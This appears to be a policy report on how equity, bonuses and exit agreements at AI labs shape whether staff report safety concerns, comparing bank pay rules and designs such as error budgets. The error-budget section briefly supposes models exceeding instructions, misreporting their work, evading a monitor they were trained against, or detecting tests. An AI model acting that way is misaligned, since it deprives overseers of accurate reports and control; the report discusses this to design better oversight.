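Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. No other known practice at an AI lab ties equity to silence so directly. Since then, several employees have spoken out at some personal loss and more than a thousand have signed a joint letter, but much less is known about those who said nothing.

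### OpenAI's exit agreements

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", a form of equity that many of them valued more than their salary. When they joined, employees agreed in writing that OpenAI would cancel their units if they didn't sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue over past disputes, so new employees had little reason to worry about this requirement.

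The document they received on leaving went much further, containing a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI and barring them from telling anyone about that promise. OpenAI also ran the only events where people could sell their units, and it could refuse to admit former employees. Someone who kept her units could therefore still worry about being unable to sell them.

These terms applied even to vested equity, which changes what an engineer weighs when deciding whether to report a concern. In the earlier example, an engineer whose $5 million in shares had all vested would keep them if she were fired, but under OpenAI's terms she could lose them all by refusing to promise silence.

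Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle advanced AI responsibly, left without signing. After Piper's report, OpenAI said it would not take equity from people who refused to sign. Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI has since removed the policy, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

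If Altman is right, OpenAI never carried out the threat. The threat could still have worked, because a person who signs to be safe never learns whether the company would have acted. But nobody has established how many of those who signed had a safety concern they would otherwise have made public. Some probably had nothing critical to say and signed without much thought.

Researchers could check whether the same former employees criticised OpenAI more often after it dropped the terms. An increase would suggest that the agreements had kept them quiet, though the scandal also gave them something new to criticise and prompted journalists to contact them. The agreements restricted what people said after leaving, so studying them would reveal little about engineers who hide bad test results from their managers.

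### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, let staff raise concerns publicly without retaliation, and create an anonymous way to report risks to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

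The signatories argued that whistleblower protections were too narrow because they focus on illegal activity. The engineer with four bad runs in 200 has seen no crime, and she may not be sure she has seen a fault. *AI Companies*, a campaign page from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), quotes the letter's point that AI companies' employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

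Whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the exit policy, according to The Information. AIWI credits Kokotajlo and the letter with influencing SB 53, a California AI law that protects whistleblowers.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up equity to leave Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that employees had to stay for six months before any of their stock vested. On the invented grant used earlier, $6 million vesting monthly over four years, an employee who left after four months would give up $750,000 that she could have collected by staying two more months.

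Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were racing to build the technology first. He said Anthropic's staff justified the race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

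Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a fault, although some headlines called him a whistleblower. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about the future because, in his view, a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. His case therefore shows that someone will give up equity to make a general warning, but it is weaker evidence of whether someone would do so to report a specific test result.

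Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, which may have made it easier for him to give up his equity in Anthropic. It also meant that he criticised OpenAI even though he would lose money if its value fell, which is the opposite of what the silence effect predicts. He treated his lack of Anthropic stock as a reason to believe him, telling Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Equity can therefore affect how much others trust a warning, as well as whether anyone gives it.

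Two senior colleagues agreed with parts of his statement while still employed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

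Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so employees had a lot to lose by alarming investors. That makes Hubinger and Marks better counterexamples to the silence effect than people who have already left. But speaking up was easier for them because they work on safety and Anthropic's leaders had warned of similar dangers. By contrast, an engineer who said that the next model had failed a test would be contradicting her managers' plans.

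Marks also observed that employees' concern rises with seniority. Senior people usually own more stock, so if he is right, a large holding does not stop people from worrying, though it could still affect what they do about it. His remark is one insider's impression, and senior staff may also worry more because they know more.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three said the company had punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers.

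Part of the dispute concerns an outside investigation that OpenAI invited after the Hugging Face attack in July. The company gave access to its records to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and to Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The table gives the researchers' side, as reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three critics of the firings.

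| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni, who helped investigate the attack | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
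| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She still had access from earlier work, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI rejected this account, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

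OpenAI reportedly fired the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The company suspected that they had leaked model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, so the company had reason to worry about secrets. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

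The disappearing messages fit either account. People may use them to hide a leak or to talk candidly without leaving a permanent record. The missing messages make it harder for the researchers to prove their innocence and for OpenAI to prove its case. OpenAI may also have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the information it wanted to protect.

Both sides could also be partly right. People who work with outside groups have sensitive conversations more often, so they have more chances to break a rule. A company that dislikes their opinions may enforce the rule more strictly against them. The best test would be to find employees who broke the same rules but had never criticised OpenAI's safety work, and see whether they kept their jobs.

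The firings can make colleagues more cautious even if they don't know who is right. An OpenAI engineer with $3 million in unvested equity might have thought that raising a concern added ten percentage points to her chance of dismissal. If the firings make her think it adds 15 points, her expected loss from speaking up rises from $300,000 to $450,000. The published reasons make this worse because they are too vague for her to tell which conversations are safe. The three researchers warned of such a chilling effect, though they have an interest in saying so and nobody has measured it.

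On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked for answers by 13 November to 11 sets of questions, including what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

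The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests, months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep releases on schedule.

These two employees raised their concern, but a launch schedule seems to have outweighed it. Boeing's engineers and the miners at Pike River had a similar experience. The reply may also have discouraged others at OpenAI from speaking up, since anyone who heard about it would have less reason to expect managers to act on a warning.

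### Do scarce researchers have leverage?

A company that badly needs its researchers may have to put up with their criticism. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) argues that a small group of top researchers has gained enormous leverage because few people can do their work. Competition has pushed pay for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They also get favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to say what they like online.

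Curi's examples mostly concern politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, abandoned plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also moved from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and a bill in California requiring independent audits. Researchers and other employees say they helped bring this about.

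An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company had a lot of internal debate, but its policy positions ultimately depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. Executives were also facing a growing political backlash against AI, so they might have changed course without pressure from staff. Even if the researchers deserve the credit, persuading a company to support a bill doesn't show that they could persuade it to delay a product.

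A highly paid researcher whom rival labs want to hire is harder to fire for raising safety concerns, but she may also have tens of millions of dollars in unvested stock to lose. An ordinary engineer has less money at stake but also less power to object. A lab could therefore tolerate its best-known critics while less famous employees remain afraid to speak.

OpenAI fired the three researchers the day before Curi's article appeared, and Curi took the firings as a sign that OpenAI would accept only limited dissent. If OpenAI's account is correct, the firings show only that scarce skills don't protect people who break confidentiality rules.

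### Safety in numbers

The July 2026 "pacing the frontier" letter is the strongest evidence that lab employees will express concern in public. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 people had signed it by September, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The signatories wanted tools for slowing the automated development of AI. In their own letter to OpenAI, the three dismissed researchers credited Wang with coining the term "pacing" for such a slowdown.

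The letter shows that concern about AI is common inside the labs and that stock does not stop people from admitting it. But signing a letter carries much less risk than reporting a concern individually. If a company retaliated by firing ten of 1,300 signatories at random, each would have about a 0.8% chance of being fired. For someone with $3 million in unvested equity, that is an expected loss of about $23,000, compared with $300,000 for the engineer who reports a fault on her own.

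Signatories also do not have to accuse their own team or manager. An engineer could sign in July and still keep quiet about four bad runs in August. She may even find keeping quiet easier if signing makes her feel she has done her part.

The letter could also make individual reports more likely by showing engineers which of their colleagues share their general worry. An engineer who later finds a fault can ask a colleague who signed to look at the results and perhaps report them with her. Two people with the same evidence are harder to dismiss as mistaken, and each can confirm the other's account if a manager retaliates.

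### Who speaks, and when

People who resign over safety often do so after years at a lab. Mills notes that, unlike Coxon, researchers who left Google over safety had presumably waited until their stock vested. One would expect this if unvested equity keeps people quiet until it vests.

But vested equity can also make it easier to speak out. An engineer with several million dollars can risk her career more easily than one with the same worries and no savings. Equity might therefore delay a warning for a few years and then make it possible. A study of only employees who hadn't vested would find that stock suppresses concerns, while a study of wealthy former employees might find the reverse. Researchers would have to follow the same people before and after vesting, and record both when they first had a concern and when they voiced it.

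Public cases also leave out everyone who stayed silent. AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety or large technology companies and had published 22 by March 2026. Six involve named people, including Kokotajlo, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen and the Microsoft engineer Shane Jones, who still works there. Most of the six first raised their concerns internally, and most later went to regulators.

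AIWI reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company, such as a change to a product or closer scrutiny from regulators. This doesn't show that speaking up always works, because someone who gave up after her manager ignored her warning would probably never appear in such a collection. The six also include cases about social media and car safety, which regulators may find easier to judge than an alignment concern.

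AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which concerned AI safety. There were more anonymous disclosures in that one year than named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. Six of the safety cases involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In one of the xAI cases, the company's safety team raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act on them.

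AIWI says that many people choose anonymity because they fear retaliation. They have a concrete reason for this fear, because one disclosure describes a tool OpenAI built that uses internal messages and email to identify which employees had seen leaked information. Anonymous cases have risen, but that could be because there are more problems to report, more journalists covering AI, or more employees at the labs, so the rise doesn't show that fear has grown. AIWI relied on public reports and did not ask the companies to confirm them, so some of the accusations may be wrong or incomplete.

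### What surveys of lab employees can show

AIWI has interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and run an anonymous survey, which can reach people who have never spoken publicly. It found that many did not know about or understand their employer's system for reporting wrongdoing, and that some suspected a report would achieve nothing or even be a trap. One former insider said that managers would automatically learn if an employee took the training on how to report. Taking the training there could therefore reveal that an employee had a concern.

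One respondent expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If that fear is common, protecting people from dismissal would solve only part of the problem. A manager can give an employee a slightly worse review or a smaller stock grant without mentioning her report, and she would struggle to prove that the report was the reason. The respondent's comment is the clearest hint from inside the labs that ordinary pay decisions could discourage reporting, but it is a single quotation. AIWI gives no sample size or response rate for the interviews or the survey, so its "large share" of uninformed employees could mean many people or only a few.

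AIWI has also designed a larger survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks whether employees know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their company evaluates reports. Every question is optional, including the one about where they work. AIWI plans to publish a report, but its description of the survey does not give the number of respondents or the response rate.

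The response rate matters a great deal when a survey asks employees whether they have withheld concerns. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees, or 10%, have withheld a safety concern. If 60% of those 100 answer the survey because they care about the subject, but only 15% of the others do, 31% of respondents will say they have withheld a concern. If only 5% of the 100 answer because the rest are afraid to, while 20% of the others answer, the figure will be under 3%.

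Anonymity makes frightened people more willing to answer, but it also makes their identities harder to check. AIWI plans to include questions that only real employees should be able to answer and to remove inconsistent responses. These checks may keep out impostors, but they can't correct for employees who ignore the invitation.

A survey could also help isolate the effect of pay by asking employees who had withheld a concern how much unvested equity they held at the time and when more was due to vest. Researchers could then compare how often employees withheld concerns before and after vesting dates, without relying on them to judge their own motives.

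## Which ways of paying people protect safety work?

If unvested equity keeps people quiet, the most direct remedy is to pay them in something else. A company can also delay bonuses, reward safety work, set rules that stop launches, or assign decisions to people who have less to gain from them. Most of the evidence about these designs comes from banks and laboratory experiments, so it supports only rough predictions about AI labs.

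### Cash for the people who judge the risk

Some AI safety researchers propose that labs pay risk evaluators in cash. Nearly everyone at a lab receives equity, including the staff who help decide whether a model is safe to build or release, so the people responsible for raising safety concerns could lose a lot of money by doing so.

The proposal is meant to reduce the silence effect. It may also make an evaluator's judgment more honest, because she has less reason to hope that four bad runs in 200 are noise. In the earlier example, an engineer with $5 million in shares, $3 million of them unvested, had to value a successful warning at more than $1.75 million before she would speak up. An evaluator who had already received the $5 million in cash would avoid both losses behind that figure.

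An engineer paid in cash could still lose her income. If she earns $1.7 million a year and would need six months to find a similar job, a ten-point rise in her chance of dismissal costs her an expected $85,000. If she has a 20% chance of being heeded, she speaks up if she values being heeded at more than $425,000. The cash has to come with her monthly pay, because deferred cash that she forfeits by leaving works much like unvested stock.

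One objection to replacing stock with cash is that equity lets a young company pay well without spending cash it may not have. At OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock per employee, replacing the stock of 100 evaluators would take $150 million in cash a year, about 2.5% of what the company awarded to all its staff. Some supporters want to replace stock with cash for every technical employee, which would cost far more.

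To keep the cost down, a lab has to decide who counts as an evaluator. Full-time testers clearly count, but an engineer who spends one day a week on tests is harder to classify, and so is an executive who makes the final decision. A lab could comply in name only by giving the title to a few people whom managers routinely overrule. Evaluators could also use their cash to buy shares in AI companies, so the lab would need to restrict their investments.

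Paying safety researchers in cash instead of equity could make them harder to recruit. If a lab doesn't replace the equity's full value, safety jobs will pay less than jobs building models, and researchers who care about both safety and money may choose to build models. Even if the cash matches the equity's value, researchers lose the chance of a very large gain. But that chance appeals most to people who are optimistic about the company, and a team whose job is to find faults may be better off without some of them.

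Another objection to refusing equity is that some employees plan to give much of theirs to charity, and would have less to give without it. Colleagues may also take a warning more seriously from someone who will lose money alongside them, and may treat a cash-paid evaluator as an outsider. Supporters reply that a lab should act on the evidence, ideally under rules it has set in advance, regardless of what the evaluator stands to lose. People outside the company may instead trust a warning more from someone without equity, since they often dismiss shareholders' warnings as marketing. Jacob Coxon cited his lack of Anthropic stock as a reason to believe him.

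One Anthropic employee who keeps equity has argued that it hardly affects their decisions. The employee has made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, and reports never thinking about its value when arguing internally for steps that would cost the company money. Because many colleagues plan to support similar causes, the employee would have almost as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even without owning shares. The employee also considers friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job much larger sources of bias than the equity.

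A critic replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical. Introspection can't settle the question, but if the employee is right about social pressure, paying people in cash would leave much of the silence about safety concerns in place.

The best evidence for cash pay is indirect. US workers filed more safety complaints when higher unemployment benefits made losing a job less costly. However, the experiment with an anonymous hotline found no significant difference between people with and without stock options. Cash may therefore help most where employees fear that their managers will identify them.

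### Separate pay for risk staff

Banks have a similar problem, because their risk staff can stop deals that earn money for everyone else. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to make those staff more independent. *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), published by the Financial Stability Forum (now the Financial Stability Board), cites surveys in which more than 80% of market participants thought pay had contributed to the build-up of risk.

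Under these principles, the business areas that risk staff oversee should have no influence over the staff's pay. Banks should also pay risk staff enough to attract capable people, since low pay would undermine their authority. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (2009) add that banks should judge risk staff mainly on how well they meet the goals of their own function.

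In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, thinks it is usually appropriate for risk staff to get a smaller share of their pay as bonuses than the people they check. It thinks the danger of undue influence is greatest when risk staff work inside another team. It also expects risk staff to have a say in a person's bonus when they are concerned about that person's behaviour.

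An AI lab could apply the same ideas by having someone outside the launch team review its evaluators, and by asking the evaluators for their views before paying the launch manager's bonus. Evaluators would then not lose a bonus for testing thoroughly or raising a warning, which would counter both the effort effect and the silence effect among them. This arrangement also fits Kaarbøe and Olsen's finding that specialists have more to gain from doing unmeasured work well.

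Banks have not completely separated risk officers' pay from profit. In the Financial Stability Board's *Effective Implementation of FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices and Implementation Standards* (2021), almost every country reported that its banks and insurers used profit and similar measures to assess chief risk officers, though these measures typically made up less than half of the assessment. Some chief risk officers were also judged on cost savings, which could encourage them to spend too little on controls.

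A lab could move evaluators out of the launch team but still cut their bonuses when revenue falls. A product manager could also influence them informally, for example by hinting at a better job on the product team. And independent pay doesn't stop executives from launching despite a clear warning.

### Deferral

Deferring a bonus gives a bank time to find out whether the work behind it was as good as it looked. The Financial Stability Forum suggests holding part of each bonus in something like an escrow account, and cancelling some or all of that part if the firm or the employee's deals do badly.

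Ordinary vesting at an AI lab protects safety work much less. As the Financial Stability Forum points out, employees forfeit unvested stock only by leaving. An engineer whose careless testing contributes to an accident will therefore keep all her shares unless the company fires her, although the shares may lose value.

The 2009 standards suggest deferring 40% to 60% of the bonuses of senior executives and other important risk-takers for at least three years, and more than 60% for those at the top. Under the standards, banks should also stop staff from buying insurance or making trades that would cancel out a loss of deferred pay. UK banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years, though some lower-paid staff are exempt. On a £1 million bonus, a bank would defer £468,000.

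Until an October 2025 reform shortened the period, some senior bank managers had to wait at least seven years to receive their full bonuses. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) justifies the change partly by analysing how long problems take to appear. Banks discovered 70% of adverse outcomes within four years of the decisions that caused them, but fewer than half within three.

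The other 30% came to light after the minimum period. Even within four years, the amount the bank can cancel shrinks as it pays out the bonus. If it pays the £468,000 in four equal yearly instalments, only £117,000 is left to cancel by the middle of the fourth year, and the bank would have to claw back the £351,000 already paid.

Deferral mainly targets the effort effect, by giving people a reason to care whether their work causes trouble later. UK rules also target silence. The PRA expects banks to consider cutting the pay of anyone who knew about a failure, or could reasonably have been expected to know, and did not report it promptly. Including people who should have known matters because a rule that punished only those who knew would give staff a reason not to look for problems.

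An engineer might still profit from keeping quiet. In the first section's example, she expected to lose only $1,000 of a $40,000 bonus through clawback. If a longer clawback period doubled the chance of anyone tracing the harm to her launch, her expected loss would rise to only $2,000. A delay would still cost her the whole $40,000, so the company would also have to stop penalising justified delays.

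### An experiment with loan officers

Delaying pay also makes it a weaker incentive. Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested this with experienced loan officers from commercial banks in India, who made 14,675 decisions on actual loan applications. The comparison scheme paid modest rewards for loans that borrowers repaid.

Loan officers who earned money for every loan they approved made more loans, but the average quality was lower, and profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the typical loan size. When officers instead earned large rewards for good loans and paid penalties for defaults, they checked applications more carefully, and profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the typical loan size.

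The researchers also delayed some payments by three months. This lowered measures of checking effort by 5% to 14% and the quality of loans by less. But the delay also reduced the harm from paying for volume.

Deferring a launch bonus may help even if the company never takes any money back. Suppose an engineer values a $10,000 bonus at only $7,000 because it will arrive in four years. If she has four days left and an even chance of finishing on time, skipping a day of tests is worth about $2,400 to her, compared with $3,400 if the bonus were paid immediately. Deferral would also weaken a bonus for finding faults, so a lab should pay that one promptly.

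Loan officers paid for volume also gave applicants better risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, regardless of the quality of the loan. A bank that relied on these ratings could mistake a worse set of loans for a safer one. This is a good reason not to pay launch bonuses to whoever writes a model's risk assessment, since executives may have little other information about the risks.

Three months is much shorter than the delays in bank rules, and officers in an experiment may care less about their reputation than they would at work. The experiment also left out most of what makes speaking up hard, such as an angry boss.

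Competition between colleagues may weaken deferral further. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) found in a laboratory that people took fewer risks when they could lose their bonuses through malus. In a later experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus worked much less well when bonuses depended on outperforming peers, as promotion at an AI lab often does. Participants did take less risk when they received a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

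Employees also want more pay if they have to wait for it. The Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority's *CP16/24* (2024) cites evidence that longer deferral may have led banks to raise total pay and to shift more of it into salaries, which they can't reduce later. If only one lab deferred bonuses, it could have trouble hiring, as Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts. The Financial Stability Forum thought changes to pay would last only if the whole industry adopted them.

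### Why banks rarely claw money back

UK rules let banks reclaim bonuses for at least seven years from most of the staff whose pay they have to defer, and for up to ten from some senior managers. But clawback is rare everywhere. The Financial Stability Board found only a few successful cases, including one against the chief executive of an Indian bank. Labour law forbids clawback in some countries. Elsewhere the employee may have left or disposed of the shares, and a lawsuit may cost more than it recovers, so banks prefer to cancel bonuses they haven't yet paid.

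Some bank employees have voluntarily returned bonuses on condition that nobody named them publicly. The bank gets its money back, but colleagues who never hear about it have no more reason to be careful than before.

Shared blame makes clawback especially hard. Suppose 50 people worked on a model that later causes serious harm. One designed the faulty component, another wrote a test that missed the fault, and a third saw odd results and took them for noise. Each can reasonably argue that the harm would not have happened without the others' mistakes, and a court may not let the company take back $40,000 from any of them.

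The company could avoid that argument by cutting everyone's bonus, which the PRA recommends for collective failures. Before launch, this would give all 50 people a reason to raise doubts. But someone who discovered the fault after launch would put $2 million of bonuses, including her own, at risk by reporting it. She would face the same pressure as workers under a team bonus for low injury counts. Exempting anyone who promptly reports a fault would protect her bonus, but it wouldn't stop her colleagues from resenting her.

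When UK banks cancelled some employees' deferred pay after a failure, no senior manager lost anything in 80% of cases, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority. The 2025 reform therefore requires banks to consider cutting pay further up the management chain. At an AI lab, cutting executives' pay would matter more than penalizing engineers if the main problem is executives who overrule warnings.

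A new employer can also remove the threat of losing deferred pay by replacing what a recruit gives up. AI labs compete hard enough for researchers that such offers could be common. An engineer who expects a rival to cover her loss has little financial reason to worry about what happens to her old employer's model.

Pay penalties are hardest to make work when a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company. Deferred shares would already be worthless, and staff might never receive deferred cash, so cancelling either would add no punishment. Clawing back past bonuses would recover very little compared with the harm. Cole and colleagues describe a smaller version of this problem in lending, where loan officers decide on sums far larger than any penalty a bank could enforce.

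Penalties based on outcomes also reward luck. Someone who takes a one in 1,000 risk of disaster each year will probably collect every bonus and leave before anything goes wrong. The Financial Stability Forum therefore recommends adjusting bonuses for risk before paying them as well as afterwards. A lab could base part of a launch bonus on how good the safety evidence was at the time, as judged by someone outside the team.

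### Safety in reviews and bonuses

Microsoft decided in 2024 to tie pay and performance reviews to security. This kind of reward targets the effort effect, because an engineer who spends a month fixing a security weakness can now cite that work at her next review.

The credit for such work has to be fairly large. In the earlier career model, with g at 0.5, reviews increase effort on safety only if a unit of that effort earns more than half as much credit as a unit of output. If a company adds a security question to its review form but still promotes people for launches, staff will learn to answer the question well without doing more security work.

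Microsoft's decision doesn't show that its products became safer. Fewer breaches could also result from better software tools, less interest from hackers or attacks that nobody noticed. A growing list of completed security tasks would be weak evidence too, because employees now have a reason to add to it. A useful test would be to introduce the new reviews to some teams before others and have outsiders attack both groups' products.

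Banks have more experience of mixing financial and other goals in pay, and their results aren't very encouraging. The Financial Stability Board found that financial results usually carried the most weight in chief executives' bonuses, and that most of the financial measures were not adjusted for risk. Australia's banking regulator, in a 2018 review of about 280 senior roles, found that pay did not consistently encourage good risk management.

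Some firms set a minimum condition, called a gateway, that executives must meet to get any bonus. Suppose safety counts for 20% of an engineer's $10,000 launch bonus. She can fail the safety part completely and still collect $8,000. If passing a safety review is a gateway instead, failing it costs her the whole $10,000, so a fast launch can't make up for poor testing.

But a gateway creates an all-or-nothing reward for passing. The launch team will pressure whoever decides borderline cases, and may choose easy tests if it has any say in them. Reviewers therefore need pay that doesn't depend on the launch.

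Even honest reviews can become a formality. When UK regulators proposed linking senior managers' bonuses to the tasks that supervisors set for them, two respondents warned of a "tick-list" mentality, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Security is also easier to assess than alignment, because an engineer can show that an attack that used to work now fails, but usually can't show that a model no longer has a hidden aim.

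### Google's error budgets

Google limits some launches with an error budget, an allowance for how much a service may fail. A target of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows about 43 minutes of downtime (0.1% of 43,200 minutes). If the service has already been down for 30 minutes and a faulty update takes it down for another 20, the team has exceeded its budget and has to stop launching new features until the service is reliable enough again.

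With the budget, careless testing can block several later launches, so a team that wants frequent launches has a reason to prevent failures, whereas without it careful testing mainly delays the next launch. In the multitask model, output and safety work become less like substitutes and may become complements.

An error budget also reduces the silence effect. An engineer who points out that 50 minutes of downtime is too much doesn't have to persuade a manager, because everyone accepted the limit beforehand. Conversely, a cautious colleague has less reason to object to a launch while plenty of the budget remains.

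Teams can still manipulate it by setting an easy target, classifying a partial failure as normal service or persuading an executive to grant exceptions. This is harder when customers notice each failure and someone outside the team does the measuring.

An AI lab could try something similar for minor misbehaviour by models that staff already use. For example, it could allow one confirmed case per 1,000 tasks of a model exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work, and stop new releases whenever the rate was higher. The engineer's four bad runs in 200 equal 20 per 1,000, so she would only need to have her result confirmed for the launch to stop, without an argument about what it meant.

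Downtime is a poor comparison for the most serious failures. Google can tolerate a few minutes of downtime a month, and many short failures help it estimate how reliable a service is, but no lab could accept even a few catastrophes. Very low failure rates are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs, a lab would need about 30,000 runs with no misbehaviour, and the result would mean little if the model detected that it was being tested.

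Unlike a service outage, misbehavior by a deceptive model might go undetected. A team could also stay within its error budget by using a weaker monitor, or by training the model against the monitor until it misbehaves in ways the monitor misses. A low count of detected incidents could therefore mean that the model is safe or that it is good at avoiding detection. Staying within the budget is poor evidence that it's safe to continue, though exceeding it can support a decision to stop.

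### Hiring, pledges and trustees

A company can also look for people who are less influenced by money. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) attributes this to Axios and adds that Dario Amodei worries about keeping employees committed to the company's mission.

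The question is meant to discourage applicants who come mainly for the money. But anyone can prepare a noble answer now that the question is public, and Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had admitted he would not be happy. If Anthropic rejects people for saying so, it may turn away honest candidates and hire people who are better at pretending.

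Hiring for character may also help less than expected. In the experiment with loan officers, personality strongly affected how carefully people checked applications, but hardly changed how they responded to incentives. Hiring conscientious engineers could therefore raise the general standard of testing, while a launch bonus would still lower it by about as much as before.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder who owns 1.4% of the company gains $1.4 million if a launch adds $100 million to its value. After giving away 80%, she keeps $280,000, far more than an ordinary launch bonus. The pledge isn't binding, so she could change her mind if the money became more tempting.

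A binding pledge to donate her shares would reduce an engineer's personal conflict of interest, but she would still have a reason to want a high share price because the causes she supports would receive more. That motive may be harder to resist than greed, since she can tell herself that a profitable launch will save lives.

Anthropic has also given trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to choose some of its directors. This is meant to influence how the company responds after an engineer raises a concern, since she can't stop a launch if everyone above her profits from it. The trustees lose no money by supporting a director who favours delay.

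Part-time trustees also gain nothing by being vigilant. The flat-salary model assumes that people do some useful work without a bonus, but these trustees may not do enough to understand a complicated company. They depend on managers for much of their information, so managers could keep them content by telling them little. The trustees may also come to share the views of the people they oversee, or hesitate to use a power if doing so would cause a public dispute.

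A company can still plan fast releases when its leader owns no shares in it. Sam Altman owned no OpenAI shares as of February 2026, yet the company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of GPT-6 Astra. It then cancelled that release, so the case doesn't rule out that his lack of shares helped.

### The designs compared

| Design | Main target | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
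| Cash pay for evaluators | Silence effect | Workers complained more about safety when losing a job cost them less | Evaluators can still fear their managers |
| Separate pay for risk staff | Effort and silence effects among evaluators | Loan officers paid for volume gave better risk ratings | Executives can ignore the evaluators |
| Deferral | Effort effect | Malus reduced risk-taking in experiments, but less when people competed with peers | Harm may appear after the money has paid out |
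| Clawback | Effort effect, and silence where the rules cover failure to report | Few successful cases at banks | Companies struggle to prove blame, and no penalty can match a disaster |
| Safety in reviews and bonuses | Effort effect | Banks' experience is mixed | Staff may produce paperwork instead of safety |
| Error budgets | Effort and silence effects | Google uses them for service failures | Counts miss rare or hidden failures |
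| Interview questions about money | Selection | Loan officers' personality affected their effort but hardly changed their response to pay | Candidates can rehearse |
| Giving pledges | Leaders' personal gain from a launch | No direct test | Founders can change their minds, and their causes still gain from a high share price |
| Trustees with no stake | Leaders who ignore warnings | No direct test | Trustees may lack information and a reason to be vigilant |

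## What makes it less costly to raise a concern?

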